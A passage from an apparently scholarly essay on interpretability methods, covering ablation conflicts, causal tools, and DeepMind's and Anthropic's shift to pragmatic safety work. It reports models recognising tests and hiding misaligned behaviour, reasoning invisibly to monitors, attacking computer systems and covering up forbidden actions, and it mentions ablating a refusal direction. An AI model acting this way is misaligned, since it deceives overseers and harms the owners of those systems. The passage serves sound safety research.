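Leavitt and Morcos are not calling for ablation to be replaced, since it is the test in both of the better hypotheses. They do say that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient for good performance. They present the strong hypothesis as separating necessity from sufficiency, but this seems wrong, because both of its experiments remove something and so test necessity.

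The strong hypothesis is also harder to refute than it looks, because duplicates of the curve neurons could mask the effect of ablating the originals. A falsifiable prediction would have to cover joint ablations as well, and specify which replacement values should give the same result. Of all the arguments here, this one is most clearly based on conflicting ablations, since class selectivity is one of its two main case studies, but its recommendation is to do better experiments.

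### The case for existing tools

The main alternative to a new paradigm is to treat the conflicts as puzzles that normal science can solve with causal and statistical tools older than the field. Much of the evidence for this view comes from studies of particular conflicts. Simpson's paradox accounts for some of the disagreement over selective neurons, and causal mediation analysis accounts for the gap between noising and denoising. Shapley's method of dividing credit, another of these older tools, dates from 1953.

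The tools can predict conflicts as well as explain them afterwards. This supports the view above, because researchers in a field in crisis cannot normally predict where its anomalies will appear. For example, the formula that Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived correctly predicted that noising and denoising would agree when the two prompts were very similar.

Still, explaining why two numbers differ does not determine which one to use. Optimal ablation, for example, gives the smallest gap, but whether that makes it the right measure depends on what "importance" means. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a mechanism always has a definite location. More careful measurement alone will not solve these problems, because they lie in the field's concepts.

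A defender of existing tools can reply that statisticians already study when data are enough to pick out one explanation, and that Méloux and colleagues approach the problem this way. That seems a good reply to the worry about location. It is a weaker reply to the worry about "importance", because researchers have to decide what they want the word to mean before any statistical method can estimate how important a component is.

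### The practical turn

Two leading teams have changed their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

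Its leading example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate was 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with that recognition, which they had derived from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without understanding most of what was happening inside the model.

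The DeepMind team gives self-repair as one reason for thinking that complete reverse-engineering is still far off, writing that because of it "we can't get clean info from causal interventions". This statement is the most direct link between problems with ablation and a change of approach. It is also stronger than Rushing and Nanda's 2024 judgement that incomplete self-repair is only a moderate problem for finding circuits. The two judgements, both of which Nanda co-wrote, are compatible, because finding the few most important heads takes much less precision than accounting for the whole network. The team's other reasons include superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders and the complexity of models that use tools over many steps. The team says its strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact.

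The practical approach also still uses interventions. The team counts successfully predicting the result of an ablation as a good proxy task. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, ablating that direction should stop the refusals. And when researchers steer a model to stop it recognising tests, they have to check that the new behaviour is not a side effect of the steering, just as they have to check for artificial effects in ablation experiments.

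Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that it now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, along with research on how models think at other levels of description. Lindsey's reasons include the following:

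- **Present-day safety work.** Developers need to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models.
- **Monitoring.** Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models.
- **Investigations.** Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why.

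None of these reasons depends on ablations giving conflicting results. They would be just as strong if ablation worked perfectly but took too long. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, which is more relevant, but that difficulty has many causes.

The practical turn is in one respect a bigger break than parameter decomposition, because it would change the field's standards, which are part of a paradigm. The DeepMind team wants the field to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks. But in Kuhn's account, new paradigms win support by resolving anomalies, and the practical turn mostly sets them aside.

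Some of the new tools read a network's state without removing anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, the researchers checked these cases with other methods, such as changing the prompt. Even an accurate description of an activation can mention something that has no influence on the answer, so researchers have to change something and observe the effect to test for influence.
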